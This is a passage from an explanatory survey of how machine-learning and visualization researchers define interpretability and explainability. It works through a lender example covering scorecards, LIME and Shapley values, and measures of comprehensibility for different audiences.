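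Sperrle, El-Assady and colleagues (2021), in *A Survey of Human-Centered Evaluations in Human-Centered Machine Learning*, examined 71 experiments from CHI and from visualization journals and conferences between 2012 and 2020. They found no standard definitions that researchers used consistently, so they wrote their own. They call a system interpretable when users can understand why it behaves in a given way under given circumstances, and transparent when users can observe and understand all its inner workings. Miller also ties interpretability to "why", whereas most of the practitioners Dhaini and colleagues interviewed tied it to a model's internals. Explainability is not among the properties Sperrle and colleagues define, but they list four properties of explanations, including trustworthiness and fidelity, their word for faithfulness.

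They describe interpretability as an inductive process, in which users form a mental model of the system and then check whether the system agrees with it. A loan officer could do this after watching the black box decide a hundred cases. She might notice that the lender refuses only people with both problems, and then correctly predict the next refusal. The black box would then come close to counting as interpretable for her, although she knows nothing about its calculation. Because she has learned which applicants the lender refuses but not the risks behind the refusals, her understanding would fail if the lender lowered the highest risk it accepts from 0.30 to 0.25. It would then also refuse applicants whose only problem is missed payments.

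In *State of the Art of Visual Analytics for eXplainable Deep Learning*, La Rosa, Blasilli and colleagues (2023) find no consensus on the difference between the two words and "do not take any side". They use "explainability" as a general term for methods that serve the aims of DARPA's programme. They call a network "self-explainable" if its design includes something that makes its results easier to explain, such as a comparison of each input with typical examples. They acknowledge that such a network does not yet fully explain how it reaches a result. Rudin would call it interpretable and place it towards the lightly constrained end of her spectrum.

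Chatzimparmpas uses the words most nearly as Rudin does, writing of "intrinsic algorithmic interpretability and post-hoc explainability". He considers both approaches indispensable, however, and does not share her low opinion of post hoc explanations. In the same article, he also describes an analyst who uses a visual dashboard to interpret source data and to comprehend models and predictions. Here "interpret" applies to the data, as in Chuang and colleagues' definition.

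He also writes of interpreting the maps produced by t-SNE, a technique that reduces data with many features to a flat picture in which similar items tend to lie near each other. Such a map can mislead, so one of his tools helps people judge which regions to trust and relate the visible patterns to the original features. Chatzimparmpas applies "interpret" or "interpretability" to data, pictures and algorithms in one short article. Readers probably don't notice, because they can tell which he means from the noun that follows "interpret", though they can't when "interpretability" appears on its own.

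| Source | What people are trying to understand | How the two words relate |
|---|---|---|
| Chuang and colleagues | The data, through a model | Interpretation goes with trust; explainability does not appear |
| Hohman and colleagues | The model | Joint name for understanding a model |
| Sperrle and colleagues | Why a system behaves as it does | Interpretability belongs to systems; explanations have properties of their own |
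| La Rosa and colleagues | A deep-learning model | Explainability is the general term |
| Chatzimparmpas | Data, models and predictions | Interpretability is intrinsic; explainability is post hoc |

These five sources differ in much the same ways as the machine-learning researchers. Some discuss the two words together, one gives explainability the broader meaning, and one distinguishes a readable model from an explanation added later. Only Chuang and colleagues offer a definition that machine-learning researchers had not put forward.

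### Explaining a model in order to change it

Visualization researchers differ more clearly in what they want explanations for. *explAIner* (Spinner, Schlegel and colleagues, 2019) presents a system built inside TensorBoard, a common tool for inspecting neural networks. Its building blocks, called explainers, apply a method such as LIME to the current state of a trained model. Each returns either an explanation or a "transition function", which refines the model into a new state. The user works on understanding the model, diagnosing its faults and refining it, then starts again with the refined model.

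Suppose the lender's developer applies LIME to several refusals and finds that the black box relies heavily on the branch where each person applied. She checks the training data and discovers that one branch had sent records only for borrowers who defaulted. She adds the missing records, retrains the model and runs LIME again on the same applicants. She also compares the old and new models on borrowers left out of the training. The explanation only needs to lead her to the faulty data, even if she never understands the rest of the model. A refused applicant cannot retrain the model, so the explanation itself has to be useful to her.

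Machine-learning researchers also use explanations to find faults. Ribeiro and colleagues, for example, used LIME to show that their newsgroup classifier relied on the word "Posting". But most definitions in machine learning describe one person examining one finished model. A visual analytics tool has to support someone through a series of models and many explanations, so Spinner and colleagues add eight functions around the loop, including quality monitoring, model comparison and a record of how the work developed.

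They tried the system with nine people, ranging from novices to model developers. Most of those who worked with models knew the general ideas of explainable AI but had little practice with its tools. The sessions collected participants' opinions of the workflow and their suggestions, so the results are evidence that people found the loop useful, but not that it helped them understand models better.

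Spinner and colleagues count visualizations as a form of explanation, along with verbal descriptions and surrogate models. Doran, Schulz and Besold (2017), in *What Does Explainable AI Really Mean?*, argue instead that a picture supplied with a decision gives the user material from which she must construct an explanation, using her own background knowledge. Two users could construct different explanations from the same picture. Doran and colleagues reserve "truly explainable" for a system that does this reasoning for the user, for example by combining the objects it has recognized in an image with stored knowledge about how such objects relate.

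The same paper classifies t-SNE as comprehensible rather than interpretable. It uses "comprehensible" for systems whose words or pictures help a user relate inputs to outputs. When Chatzimparmpas, a visualization researcher, speaks of interpreting a t-SNE map, he means working out what the map shows about the data, whereas "interpretable" in Doran and colleagues' sense requires a person to follow the mathematics that produced the map.

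AI researchers disagree among themselves about whether a picture can be an explanation, so this is not simply a disagreement between them and visualization researchers. Montavon and colleagues count a heatmap over an image's pixels as an explanation. If a lender asked for "explanations", a supplier who agreed with Montavon or with Spinner could provide a bar chart of contributions, but Doran and colleagues would say that the loan officer still had to do the explaining.

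### Who the pictures are for

*Visualization for Trust in Machine Learning Revisited* (Chatzimparmpas, Kucher and Kerren, 2023) gives the broadest count of the techniques visualization researchers have built. It classifies 542 techniques collected by September 2023, each of which can have more than one intended audience.

| Intended audience | Techniques | Share of 542 |
|---|---|---|
| Practitioners and domain experts | 424 | 78% |
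| Machine-learning experts | 204 | 38% |
| Model developers | 113 | 21% |
| Beginners | 104 | 19% |

A domain expert, such as a doctor or a credit analyst, knows the subject but has not necessarily studied machine learning. Such experts usually care more about their patients or borrowers than about the model. The many techniques for them might therefore suggest that Chuang and colleagues' view is typical of the field after all.

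The purposes of the techniques do not support this. Among the techniques concerned with the learning method itself, the largest group, with 314 techniques, aims to help people understand or explain the method. Another 271 techniques help people compare structures in the processed data, and 174 help them find outliers, or items unlike the rest. Many techniques do several of these things. Visualization researchers evidently work on understanding both data and models, but the counts don't show which of the two they would call interpretability.

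Most of the techniques also deal with a different kind of model from the thesis browser's. About 69% concern supervised learning, which the lender uses. About 35% concern unsupervised learning, which looks for patterns in examples that aren't labeled with right answers, as a topic model does. Definitions in which the model is the thing to be understood fit the larger group better, because people usually want to know why a supervised model gave a particular answer. This is another reason to think that Chuang and colleagues' definition reflects their task.

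Domain experts are not always the people a decision affects. For example, a credit analyst may use a dashboard every day that the applicant never sees. La Rosa and colleagues reviewed more than 60 papers, all on deep learning, and they ask for more systems that support end users.

Chatzimparmpas, Kucher and Kerren found that users had not evaluated 196 of the 542 techniques, or about 36%, down from 51% three years earlier. Some of these may have been tested numerically on benchmark data, but for all 196, the claim that they help people understand something rests on their designers' judgement.

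Visualization researchers might also use the words differently because they work somewhat apart from other fields. The techniques in the collection come mostly from visualization conferences and journals, and Chatzimparmpas and colleagues suggest that visualization researchers struggle to reach other fields, or that experts elsewhere don't know what visualization offers. The largest group of connected co-authors accounts for about 70% of the links in the network, up from about 41% in 2020. A group that works together this closely and publishes mainly for its own members could easily develop its own vocabulary. But even if few machine-learning researchers read visualization papers, Hohman, La Rosa and their colleagues show that visualization researchers read machine-learning papers and copy definitions from them, which may have kept the vocabulary the same.

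### Has anyone measured the difference?

To show that two communities use a word differently, someone would have to compare many papers from each. Doran and colleagues came closest, but they did not cover visualization conferences. They counted words containing "explain", "interpret" or "compreh" in conference proceedings from 2007 to 2016 in language processing, neural networks, computer vision and cognitive science, and adjusted the counts to compare years and conferences of different sizes.

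Cognitive scientists used "explain" and related words far more than the other three groups. Doran and colleagues suggest this is because cognitive science exists to explain the mind. They plot the results only for "explain" and say that the other two words followed a similar pattern. Among neural-network researchers, "explain" was more prominent in 2008 and rose slightly in 2016.

Doran and colleagues also looked at which words occurred unusually often within 20 words of an explanation term. For language researchers, these included "features", "examples" and "words", and for neural-network researchers, "methods", "algorithms" and "results". Computer-vision papers fell in between, with words about images and objects as well as words about using images to produce outputs. In cognitive science, the words included "participant", "task" and "effect". They conclude that researchers sometimes want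 to know how a system works and sometimes how it dealt with a particular input.

The method is too coarse to support much more than that. A search for "explain" picks up sentences such as "we explain the algorithm below", and a search for "compreh" picks up "comprehensive". The abstract describes an analysis of paper titles, but the method section describes proceedings, so it is unclear how much text the search covered. The study also did not compare the words around "interpret" with those around "explain", which would be necessary to find out whether a community distinguishes the two. The neighbouring words may simply reflect each field's subject matter, such as images in computer vision.

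No study seems to have made even this rough comparison between machine learning and visualization. Researchers from the two fields had at least one obvious occasion to make it, when they met at Seminar 19452 at Schloss Dagstuhl, a centre for informatics in Germany. Doran and colleagues had developed their ideas at an earlier Dagstuhl seminar on human-like neural-symbolic computing.

A useful study would take papers from both fields in the same years and record, for each use of "interpret" or "explain", whether the object is data, a model, a prediction or a picture. It would separate supervised from unsupervised models, so that a difference in subject matter was not mistaken for a difference in language. It would also compare the gap between the fields with the variation within each, which is wide. Sperrle and colleagues found no consistent definitions across their 71 experiments, and machine-learning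 researchers have taken at least six positions on how the two words relate.

On present evidence, a reader can infer very little about what an author means by "interpretability" from the fact that she works in visualization. This conclusion rests mainly on surveys, and people who write surveys are more likely than most to look up other people's definitions. Visualization researchers who write about a single tool may use the words more loosely, or more as Chuang and colleagues do.

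### Studying models or studying people

When visualization researchers criticize AI research, they seldom object to its vocabulary. Chatzimparmpas writes that much of this research has fallen short of addressing human needs, and adds that psychologists and cognitive scientists have long studied trust, interpretability and explainability. Hohman and colleagues cite Miller to make a similar point. This suggests a different division, between researchers who study how an explanation relates to the model and those who study how it relates to a person.

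The lender's attribution shows how those two questions differ. A technical researcher could find, without meeting an applicant, that the attribution predicts 0.50 for someone with only missed payments, while the black box returns 0.30. A human-centred researcher would show the attribution to applicants and ask what they had learned. An applicant with both missed payments and debt might read it correctly and conclude that clearing her debt would leave her at 0.50. Neither researcher alone would discover that she had understood the explanation and been misled by it.

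Studies of people can also contradict the idea that interpretability is a property of a model. Sperrle and colleagues describe an experiment by Cheng and colleagues that compared interactive explanations of an algorithm with static ones. The interactive explanations improved both participants' measured understanding and their self-reported understanding. If changing only the interface changes understanding, a designer cannot tell from the algorithm alone how well people will understand it. Rudin could reply that people can understand some models, such as the scorecard, with much less help from an interface.

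Some machine-learning researchers also take a human-centred view. Doshi-Velez and Kim's most demanding test measures whether an explanation helps its intended users do their work, and Barredo Arrieta and colleagues include the audience in their definition of explainable AI. Visualization researchers, meanwhile, often leave people out. Sperrle and colleagues included only papers that involved users in an evaluation, and even among these just 14% measured interpretability. About twice as many gave interpretability as a motive without testing whether they had achieved it. None measured fidelity, so the experiments could not show whether the explanations accurately described the models.

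Asking who needs to understand what is more useful than asking which field an author works in. Sperrle and colleagues cite Wortman Vaughan and Wallach, who argue that for some people an understandable dataset, training algorithm or performance measure could matter more than an understandable model. The Parkinson's researcher needed to know what the patients were doing when the sensors recorded them, and a regulator might want to know how the lender measured its error rate.

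Doran and colleagues give the example of a doctor, whom most patients treat as a black box that turns symptoms and test results into a diagnosis. When she explains a diagnosis to a patient, she points to the main indicators in the tests and leaves out how the tests work. She explains the same diagnosis to another doctor by tracing the technical steps that led to it from the symptoms and results, so that her colleague can check them. In Doran and colleagues' terms, she is comprehensible to the patient and interpretable to the other doctor.

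## Why is interpretability tied to a domain?

The doctor describes one diagnosis in two ways because her patient and her colleague know different things. Researchers often describe this kind of dependence by saying that interpretability is domain-specific. Rudin says this too, and concludes that "interpretability" cannot have an all-purpose definition. But "domain" has at least three meanings in this literature, and the claim may be true for only some of them.

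A domain can be a field of application, the area in which people use a model, such as medicine or lending. It can be a representation space, the kind of object in which someone expresses an explanation, such as pixels, words or abstract vectors. It can also be audience knowledge, what the person receiving the explanation already knows. When a doctor explains a diagnosis in words to a patient and to another doctor, the field of application and the representation space are the same, and only the listeners' knowledge differs.

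### Constraints that suit the field

Rudin mostly uses "domain" to mean the field of application. Her argument starts from the view that designers make a model interpretable by constraining its form. The lender's models illustrate three of the constraints she mentions. Monotonicity means that raising a feature can only move the output in one direction, so an applicant knows that paying off a debt will never count against her. Additivity means that each feature's contribution doesn't depend on the other features. Sparsity means that the model uses few features.

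The scorecard satisfies all three constraints. The black box's four risks happen to be monotonic, since each problem raises the risk, but they are not additive. If they were additive, an applicant with both problems would have a risk of 0.10 + 0.20 + 0.10 = 0.40 instead of 0.80.

Rudin's next premise is that the data and the task determine which constraints make a model easier to understand. She recommends sparsity for tables of meaningful features, because people can hold only about seven items in mind at once. In a photograph, every pixel is a feature, and a network that identified birds from five pixels would be sparse but no easier to understand. For images, she looks instead at how experts explain an identification to each other, usually by pointing to parts of the picture.

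Chen, Li and colleagues built a network that works in a similar way. It compares parts of a new photograph with parts of training photographs, such as the head and throat of a clay-colored sparrow. It then adds up the weighted similarities for each species and chooses the species with the highest total. A birdwatcher can see which parts the network matched to make its choice, but not why those parts scored as similar, because the network learns its own measure of similarity.

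From these premises Rudin concludes that no single definition of interpretability can fit every field. Rudin and colleagues put the idea into a formula. Developers look for the model with the lowest value of

average error + constant × interpretability penalty

among the models that satisfy an interpretability constraint. The constant sets how much accuracy they will give up for a more readable model. The formula is the same everywhere, but people who know the field have to supply the penalty and the constraint. A lender might penalize each extra feature and make monotonicity a constraint. Rudin's medical example is a model of recovery after prostate surgery, in which Wang and colleagues constrained both the predicted recovery and its uncertainty to be realistic. Developers may have to revise their definition several times with experts before it works.

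The premises don't fully support Rudin's conclusion. They show that different models need different constraints, but Rudin and colleagues give all the constraints the same purpose: to make a model, its predictions or the data easier for people to understand. That purpose could serve as a general definition. Rudin also compares interpretability with predictive performance, which researchers measure in different ways depending on the task. But all those measures compare predictions with what happened, so researchers can agree on what performance means while disagreeing about how to measure it. The comparison is a good argument for several measures of interpretability, but not for several definitions.

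Rudin's examples also depend more on the type of data than on the field. A hospital may use a scorecard for sleep apnea and a neural network to read scans. Both are medical, but sparsity helps only with the scorecard, which has more in common with the lender's scorecard than with the network. Rudin and colleagues arrange their guide to choosing a technique by type of data, recommending, for example, scoring systems for fairly clean tables and networks with separated concepts for images and text.

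The domain matters more when a constraint on a model depends on facts about the subject. One such constraint is monotonicity, which requires the prediction to move in only one direction as an input increases. A lender can reasonably require predicted risk to rise with debt, because that agrees with what people know about credit. A hospital that predicts deaths from body temperature can't apply the same constraint, because both fever and hypothermia are dangerous.

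Explanations can also differ within one field. *Interpretable Machine Learning for Football Performance Analysis* (2026) compares how much explanations change for elite and university football when training starts from different random settings. The elite explanations stayed much the same, while the university ones varied considerably, especially with more flexible models. The study concludes that interpretability depends on the domain, meaning the competition that supplied the data. This is a good reason to check an explanation again when a model moves to a new setting. But the result is only about repeatability, and a coach could still be unable to understand a repeatable explanation.

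### A space that people can make sense of

*Methods for Interpreting and Understanding Deep Neural Networks* (Montavon, Samek and Müller, 2017) defines interpretation as mapping an abstract concept "into a domain that the human can make sense of", where "domain" means the representation space. Hohman and colleagues borrowed this definition.

Images and texts are interpretable domains because people can look at them or read them. Word embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent words inside a model, are not interpretable, and neither are undocumented features. If the lender told an applicant that "feature 17" had contributed 0.40 to her risk, she would learn nothing until someone told her that feature 17 stood for missed payments.

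Montavon and colleagues say they set aside the field of application to concentrate on ideas that apply across fields. For them, interpretability depends on the representation space but not on whether the model is used in medicine or lending. Someone could cite them for or against the claim that interpretability is domain-specific.

They describe one way of carrying out the mapping, called activation maximization. Inside a network, the concept "boat" is only a number that rises when the network detects a boat. To turn it into something visible, a program searches for the input x with the highest value of

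log p(class | x) − λ‖x‖²

The first term rewards inputs that the network confidently assigns to the class. The second penalizes inputs that are far from blank, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The input that scores highest overall is called a prototype of the class.

The lender's black box is small enough for us to do this by hand. If each problem counts as 1 when present and 0 when absent, ‖x‖² is the number of problems.

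| Applicant | Log of the risk | Value when λ = 0.1 | Value when λ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither problem | −2.30 | −2.30 | −2.30 |
| Missed payments only | −1.20 | −1.30 | −3.20 |
| High debt only | −1.61 | −1.71 | −3.61 |
| Both problems | −0.22 | −0.42 | −4.22 |

The prototype of a borrower who defaults has both problems when the penalty is weak, as anyone would expect, but neither when it is strong, because the search then gives more weight to a blank input than to the risk. The black box is the same in both cases, so the person who chose λ is responsible for the difference.

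The same thing happens with images, where a simple penalty tends to produce mostly grey pictures with a few edges and patches of colour. Montavon and colleagues get more natural pictures by replacing the penalty with a model of what real images look like. They warn that if the image model fits its data too closely, it can hide faults in the network, because the picture then shows, for example, what real boats look like instead of what the network responds to. A picture can therefore become easier to understand while becoming less faithful to the network.

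Pixels are not always the most useful space for explaining image classifiers either. In *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017) point out that image classifiers work on low-level features, while people think in concepts. Their method lets users choose a concept, such as stripes, and measures how sensitive the network's prediction of "zebra" is to that concept. Users can only test concepts they have thought of, so what they learn about the network depends partly on what they know about zebras.

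*A Survey on Neural Network Interpretability* (2020) builds dependence on a domain into its definition of interpretability by requiring the terms of an explanation to come from knowledge related to the task or from common knowledge. *From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation* (2022) similarly warns that the meaning people give a single network unit is often subjective and depends on the observer.

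"The human" in Montavon and colleagues' definition is too vague, because whether a person can make sense of a representation space depends on what she knows. Anyone can look at the pixels of a chest scan, but most patients can't make sense of them as a radiologist can. The space also sets some limits that apply to everyone, since even an expert can't look at three hundred coordinates and see which word they stand for.

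### What the audience already knows

In *Explainable AI (XAI)*, Saeed and Omlin (2021) reviewed 58 papers, most of them surveys, and proposed their own distinction between explainability and interpretability. They define explainability as providing insights to a particular audience to meet a need, and interpretability as the degree to which those insights make sense given what the audience knows about the domain. The same attribution could therefore be interpretable to a loan officer but not to an applicant. They call their distinction "not ideal" and present it as a first step.

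Saeed and Omlin ask whether an explanation is consistent with the audience's knowledge, but people can be wrong about their own subject. Suppose a loan officer believes that missed payments and high debt are separate problems whose effects add up. The attribution of 0.40 and 0.30 would fit her belief, while a report that the two problems compound would seem odd to her. But they do compound in the black box, so the report is correct and her reading of the attribution would be wrong. An explanation can score well on Saeed and Omlin's definition because it repeats the audience's mistakes, so someone has to test its faithfulness separately.

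Kovalerchuk, Ahmad and Teredesai (2020), in *Survey of Explainable Machine Learning with Visual and Granular Methods beyond Quasi-explanations*, avoid part of this difficulty by separating understanding from agreement. They call a model explainable if an expert in the field understands the model and how to apply it to new cases. They call it explained only if the expert also accepts it because it is accurate enough and consistent with knowledge from outside the dataset.

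For example, a rule might assign patients to a high-risk group when three measurements pass certain limits. A doctor who knows the measurements can apply the rule without seeing a medical reason for it to work, so the rule is explainable but not yet explained. Kovalerchuk and colleagues compare this with Kepler's laws, which described how the planets move before physicists had a theory of why they move that way.

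A model is quasi-explainable if its explanation uses terms foreign to the field where the model is used, such as distances, weights or hidden layers. A data scientist may follow such an explanation easily while a doctor still regards the model as a black box. Sometimes the mismatch is only in the level of detail. A doctor may be sure that high blood pressure is relevant to heart disease but much less sure of the exact number at which "high" begins. In earlier work, a radiologist wrote rules using words such as "large", a second model used numerical thresholds derived from data, and the radiologist then checked whether the two were consistent.

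Kovalerchuk and colleagues argue that linear models are not interpretable in general. For example, adding a patient's temperature to her blood pressure produces a quantity with no medical meaning. The weights can also mislead because they depend on the units of measurement.

Suppose, for example, that a courier company scores parcels by adding 0.3 for each decimetre of length and 2 for each kilogram of mass. A parcel that is 20 decimetres long and has a mass of 4 kilograms scores 0.3 × 20 + 2 × 4 = 14. Mass seems to matter more, because its weight in the model is 2 and the weight for length is 0.3. If the company measures length in metres instead, the weight for length becomes 3, because a metre is ten decimetres, and the same parcel scores 3 × 2 + 2 × 4 = 14. Every parcel keeps its score, but length now seems to matter more.

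Readers can easily make this mistake when a chart shows the two weights as bars without units. Keeping the units in mind prevents it, because "0.3 per decimetre" and "2 per kilogram" can't be compared directly. Comparing contributions instead of weights would help, since length contributes 6 points and mass contributes 8 in both versions, although contributions depend on the choice of baseline.

Kovalerchuk and colleagues prefer to replace the weighted sum with rules. Suppose parcels that score 12 or more need two people to carry them. One rule could be that any parcel at least 2 metres long and weighing at least 3 kilograms needs two people. A courier can use this rule without knowing what a point is. It misses a parcel 1 metre long weighing 5 kilograms, which scores 13, so the company needs more rules. Kovalerchuk and colleagues accept that the full set may be large, and suggest showing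 each user only the rule that applies to her case. But the rules only approximate the sum, so, like any surrogate, they can give the wrong answer for parcels close to the limit.

Judging a variable's importance from the rules also requires knowledge of the field, because only someone who knows the subject can say which differences matter. Kovalerchuk and colleagues imagine a rule that covers a range of 10 metres and 50 kilograms. If differences below 2 metres and 5 kilograms don't matter, the range spans 5 meaningful units of length and 10 of mass, so they consider the model more sensitive to length. If the threshold for mass is 25 kilograms instead, the range spans only 2 units of mass, and they consider the model more sensitive to mass.

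Rejecting the lender's scorecard because it adds missed payments to debt would be a mistake, though this view, taken strictly, would count that against it.

The features are yes-or-no answers, so changing the units cannot change the points. Loan officers also work with points every day, as doctors do with the sleep-apnea card, and a term is no longer foreign to a field once people in that field have learned it.

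Familiar words can also cause misunderstanding. *Not All Interpretation Methods Are Created Equal* (2026) gives the example of "bias", which means an estimator's systematic error to a statistician but suggests discrimination to a regulator. Neither would find the word foreign, so an explanation that used it could pass Kovalerchuk and colleagues' test with both and still leave them believing different things about the model.

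*A Framework for Generating Artificial Datasets* (2025) reports a more general argument by Zhou and Danks that interpretability is not an intrinsic property of a model. Engineers, users and the people a decision affects have different goals, and Zhou and Danks want to measure interpretability against those goals. However, researchers have no clear criteria for doing so.

### One measure for every field

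*Interpreting "Interpretability" and Explaining "Explainability" in Machine Learning in Physics* (2026) tries to remove interpretability's dependence on the audience, which seems to rule out measuring it the same way everywhere. It calls interpretability "entirely data and domain-knowledge agnostic" and bases it mainly on the model's form, meaning how easily a user can compute, approximate or describe the model. It puts the model's scientific content under explainability. On this view, the scorecard would be just as interpretable if its two lines read "x₁" and "x₂" instead of "missed payments" and "high debt", because the addition would be the same.

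A better objection to the claim that interpretability is domain-specific is that we can measure it for a given audience by testing how well that audience performs. *Ultra-Strong Machine Learning* (Muggleton, Schmid and colleagues, 2018) defines the comprehensibility of a program P for a population S, written C(S, P), as the mean accuracy with which people from S can use P to classify new cases after studying it briefly and without looking at it again. The idea comes from reading tests for schoolchildren, who read a passage and then answer questions about it. The measure is close to Doshi-Velez and Kim's forward simulation, but its formula includes the population.

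Suppose P is the lender's scorecard, printed without a definition of "high debt". Loan officers know it means debts above 40% of annual income, but applicants don't. Each person studies the card and then decides a series of cases, each giving an imaginary applicant's income, debts and payment record. The four kinds of imaginary applicant are equally common.

The loan officers get every case right, so C is 1 for them. The applicants also get every case without missed payments right, because totals of 0 and 2 both lead to approval. When there are missed payments, the decision depends on whether the debt is high, and an applicant who has to guess will be right half the time. An applicant's expected accuracy over all cases is therefore ½ × 1 + ½ × ½ = 0.75. The card and the formula are the same for both groups, but the value depends on S. If the lender printed the 40% limit on the card, the applicants'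 value would rise to 1.

The mix of cases matters too. If only one case in ten involved missed payments, applicants who guessed on those cases would score 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × ½ = 0.95. The field of application can therefore change the value even when the model and audience stay the same.

Muggleton and colleagues call a name in a program public for a population if it is part of every member's background knowledge, and private otherwise. "High debt" is public for the loan officers and private for the applicants.

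Muggleton and colleagues tested how names affect people's understanding of programs. They asked 78 cognitive-science students seven questions about each of four programs defining family relations such as "grandparent". Some students saw familiar words such as "father", and others saw meaningless labels such as "q1". The familiar names made the programs easier to understand, although the logic was the same. Students who could say what the grandparent program described scored 6.56 out of 7 on average, compared with 5.04 for those who named it wrongly. Recognizing the relation may have helped students answer the questions, but Muggleton and colleagues acknowledge that being good at the questions may instead have helped students recognize it.

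This result is a problem for a definition based on form alone. *Interpreting "Interpretability" and Explaining "Explainability" in Machine Learning in Physics* describes interpretability by what a user can do, and the experiment suggests that changing only the names changes what users can do. Researchers can still study a model's form separately from its vocabulary, but a lender can't tell from a measure of form whether its applicants will understand the card.

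Other results also suggest that the value depends on the population. In a pilot study, 13 of 16 computer-science students with a strong background in logic and programming answered every question correctly. The 78 students in the main experiment had less experience and averaged about 4.2 out of 7 on the hardest program. The pilot used paper and the main experiment ran online, so this was not a controlled comparison.

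In a second experiment, Muggleton and colleagues restated the grandparent problem in terms of an invented branch of chemistry. Only one of 22 students could find the rule from examples. The other 21 averaged 1.76 out of 7 on the test, and 5.24 after reading the rules that a learning program derived from the same examples. Another 21 students, who saw the rules without first trying to find them, averaged 4.33, which was not significantly different. The same definition of comprehensibility and the same kind of test worked for both family relations and chemistry.

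Researchers have extended the measure from programs to explanations of them. *Beneficial and Harmful Explanatory Machine Learning* (2020) compares people who study an explanation with people who study only examples, and defines beneficial and harmful effects for a particular group of people. *Ultra Strong Machine Learning* (Ai, Langer and colleagues, 2025) uses this comparison to find out whether explanations can teach people to locate faults efficiently. The best strategy is to choose the test that divides the possible faults most evenly. With eight possible faults, a four-and-four split gives 1 bit of information, while a one-and-seven split gives only about 0.54.

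Participants learned the strategy on electrical circuits and then tried it on circuits, water pipes and ordered lists. Among the 144 people in the analysis, neither explanations generated by language models nor short ones written by experts made a significant difference overall. In an exploratory analysis of the 56 people who had done well on their first problem, the experts' explanations improved performance on circuits, and the generated ones did not. This subgroup result needs to be replicated, but it is what one would expect if an explanation's value depends on who reads it. Language models acting as judges had rated the generated explanations above handwritten templates from earlier studies, so their ratings were a poor substitute for testing the explanations on people.

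*The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) similarly concludes from this work that experiments should test whether people can use an explanation correctly, and that different scientists may need different explanations. Kovalerchuk and colleagues, who insist on explanations in the language of the field, also use C(S, P) to answer Molnar's statement that interpretability has no mathematical definition.

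The measure covers only one kind of understanding. A doctor could apply a rule perfectly, and so score 1, without seeing any medical reason to believe it. In Kovalerchuk and colleagues' terms, C can show that a model is explainable but not that it is explained. Partial understanding also scores low. Someone who looks briefly at a deep network may learn something useful about which features it relies on, but she still can't run the network in her head.

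### Which domain matters

The audience's knowledge has the strongest case for being included in the definition of interpretability. C(S, P) has no value until someone specifies S, and even the definition based on form refers to a user. A lender's claim that its scorecard is interpretable is therefore incomplete unless the lender says to whom. For example, it could say that anyone who knows the 40% limit can work out the decision on their own application, which an applicant or a regulator could check.

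The representation space matters because an explanation has to take some form, and no one can understand some forms. Whether a particular person can understand the others again depends on what she knows.

The field of application is a less reliable guide. A loan officer and an applicant belong to the same field but can differ greatly in what they understand, and a loan officer and a doctor may read scorecards equally well. Knowing the field still helps a developer guess who will read the model, what type of data it will use and which constraints will fit the facts. Rudin is right that no single design suits every field, but a developer who moves from lending to medicine can keep the same definition and test of interpretability. She will need doctors to help choose the features and other doctors to take the test.

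## Is explainability really general?

Many researchers treat explainability, by contrast, as possible for any model in any field. Barredo Arrieta and colleagues, for example, hold that people can explain a model whatever its design. The technical argument for this view is that programs such as LIME and SHAP need only a model's inputs and outputs, so developers can run them on any model. The philosophical argument is that the standard accounts of scientific explanation fit a neural network as well as they fit a magnet or a living cell.

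### Explaining a model from the outside

Ribeiro and colleagues designed LIME to treat every model as a black box, so that people could also use it on kinds of model that did not exist yet. On a laptop, it explained a prediction by a collection of 1,000 decision trees in under three seconds, using 5,000 altered copies of the case. Explaining a prediction by Inception, a large image network, took about ten minutes. The time depends on how many copies LIME makes and how long the model takes to process each one, but the procedure is the same. LIME returns the explanation

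ξ(x) = argmin L(f, g, πₓ) + Ω(g)

where "argmin" means "the g with the lowest value of". Here x is the case, f is the model, and g is a candidate explanation from a family G of simple models, such as weighted sums. The weight πₓ(z) is larger the more closely an altered copy z resembles x. L measures how badly g imitates f on the copies, and Ω(g) measures how complex g is. For weighted sums, Ribeiro and colleagues use

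L(f, g, πₓ) = Σ πₓ(z) × (f(z) − g(z′))², with πₓ(z) = exp(−D(x, z)² / σ²)

The sum runs over all the copies. D is the distance between x and the copy, and σ sets how quickly the weight falls with distance. The list z′ contains a 1 for each readable feature that the copy keeps and a 0 for each one it loses. Ribeiro and colleagues also limit explanations to K features by making Ω infinite for any explanation that uses more.

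These formulas use the model only through f(z), its output for a copy z. They don't refer to the model's layers, rules or parameters, so LIME works on any model.

We can do the fitting by hand for the lender's black box, because the applicant with both problems has only four possible copies, including herself. If σ is very large, all four count equally, and the best weighted sum is 0.00 + 0.40 for missed payments + 0.30 for high debt. It gives her a risk of 0.70 instead of 0.80, and it is also wrong by 0.10 for each of the other three copies. If σ is very small, the copy with neither problem hardly counts, and the best sum approaches −0.30 + 0.60 for missed payments + 0.50 for high debt. This sum is right for her and for people with one problem, but it gives people with neither problem an impossible risk of −0.30. Both sums follow correctly from the formula, and the black box does not determine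 σ.

Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, wanted to remove this kind of arbitrariness. They noticed that LIME and five other methods all produce a constant plus one number for each feature. They then set three conditions for those numbers:

- Local accuracy: the constant and the numbers add up to the model's output for the case. The sum that gave 0.70 fails this condition.
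- Missingness: a feature that is absent from the case gets zero.
- Consistency: if the model changes so that a feature contributes at least as much as before, whatever the other features are, its number does not fall.

Only one set of numbers meets all three conditions. These are the Shapley values, which come from a rule in game theory for dividing what a group of players earns together. The value for feature i is

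φᵢ = Σ ( s! (M − s − 1)! / M! ) × ( v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) )

M is the number of features. The sum runs over every set S of features that leaves out i, including the empty set, and s is the number of features in S. v(S) is the model's output when the features in S have the applicant's values and the rest count as missing. S ∪ {i} is S with i added, so v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) is the change in the output when i is added to S. The fraction is the share of all possible orders of the features in which exactly those in S come before i, so φᵢ is the average of this change over all orders.

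Kernel SHAP, which works with any model, finds these values by fitting a weighted sum as LIME does, but with weights that Lundberg and Lee derived from the three conditions. The number of sets doubles with each extra feature, so for models with many features it has to use a sample of the sets. Lundberg and Lee also provide faster versions for particular kinds of model. According to Mumuni and Mumuni, methods for any model are more versatile, but methods for one kind of model can use details of its design to give a better explanation.

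### One applicant, several baselines

Most models can't accept an input with missing features, so something has to stand in for them. This is where the baseline comes in. If the baseline is an applicant with neither problem, v is 0.10 for the empty set, 0.30 for missed payments, 0.20 for high debt and 0.80 for both. With two features, each order has a weight of ½:

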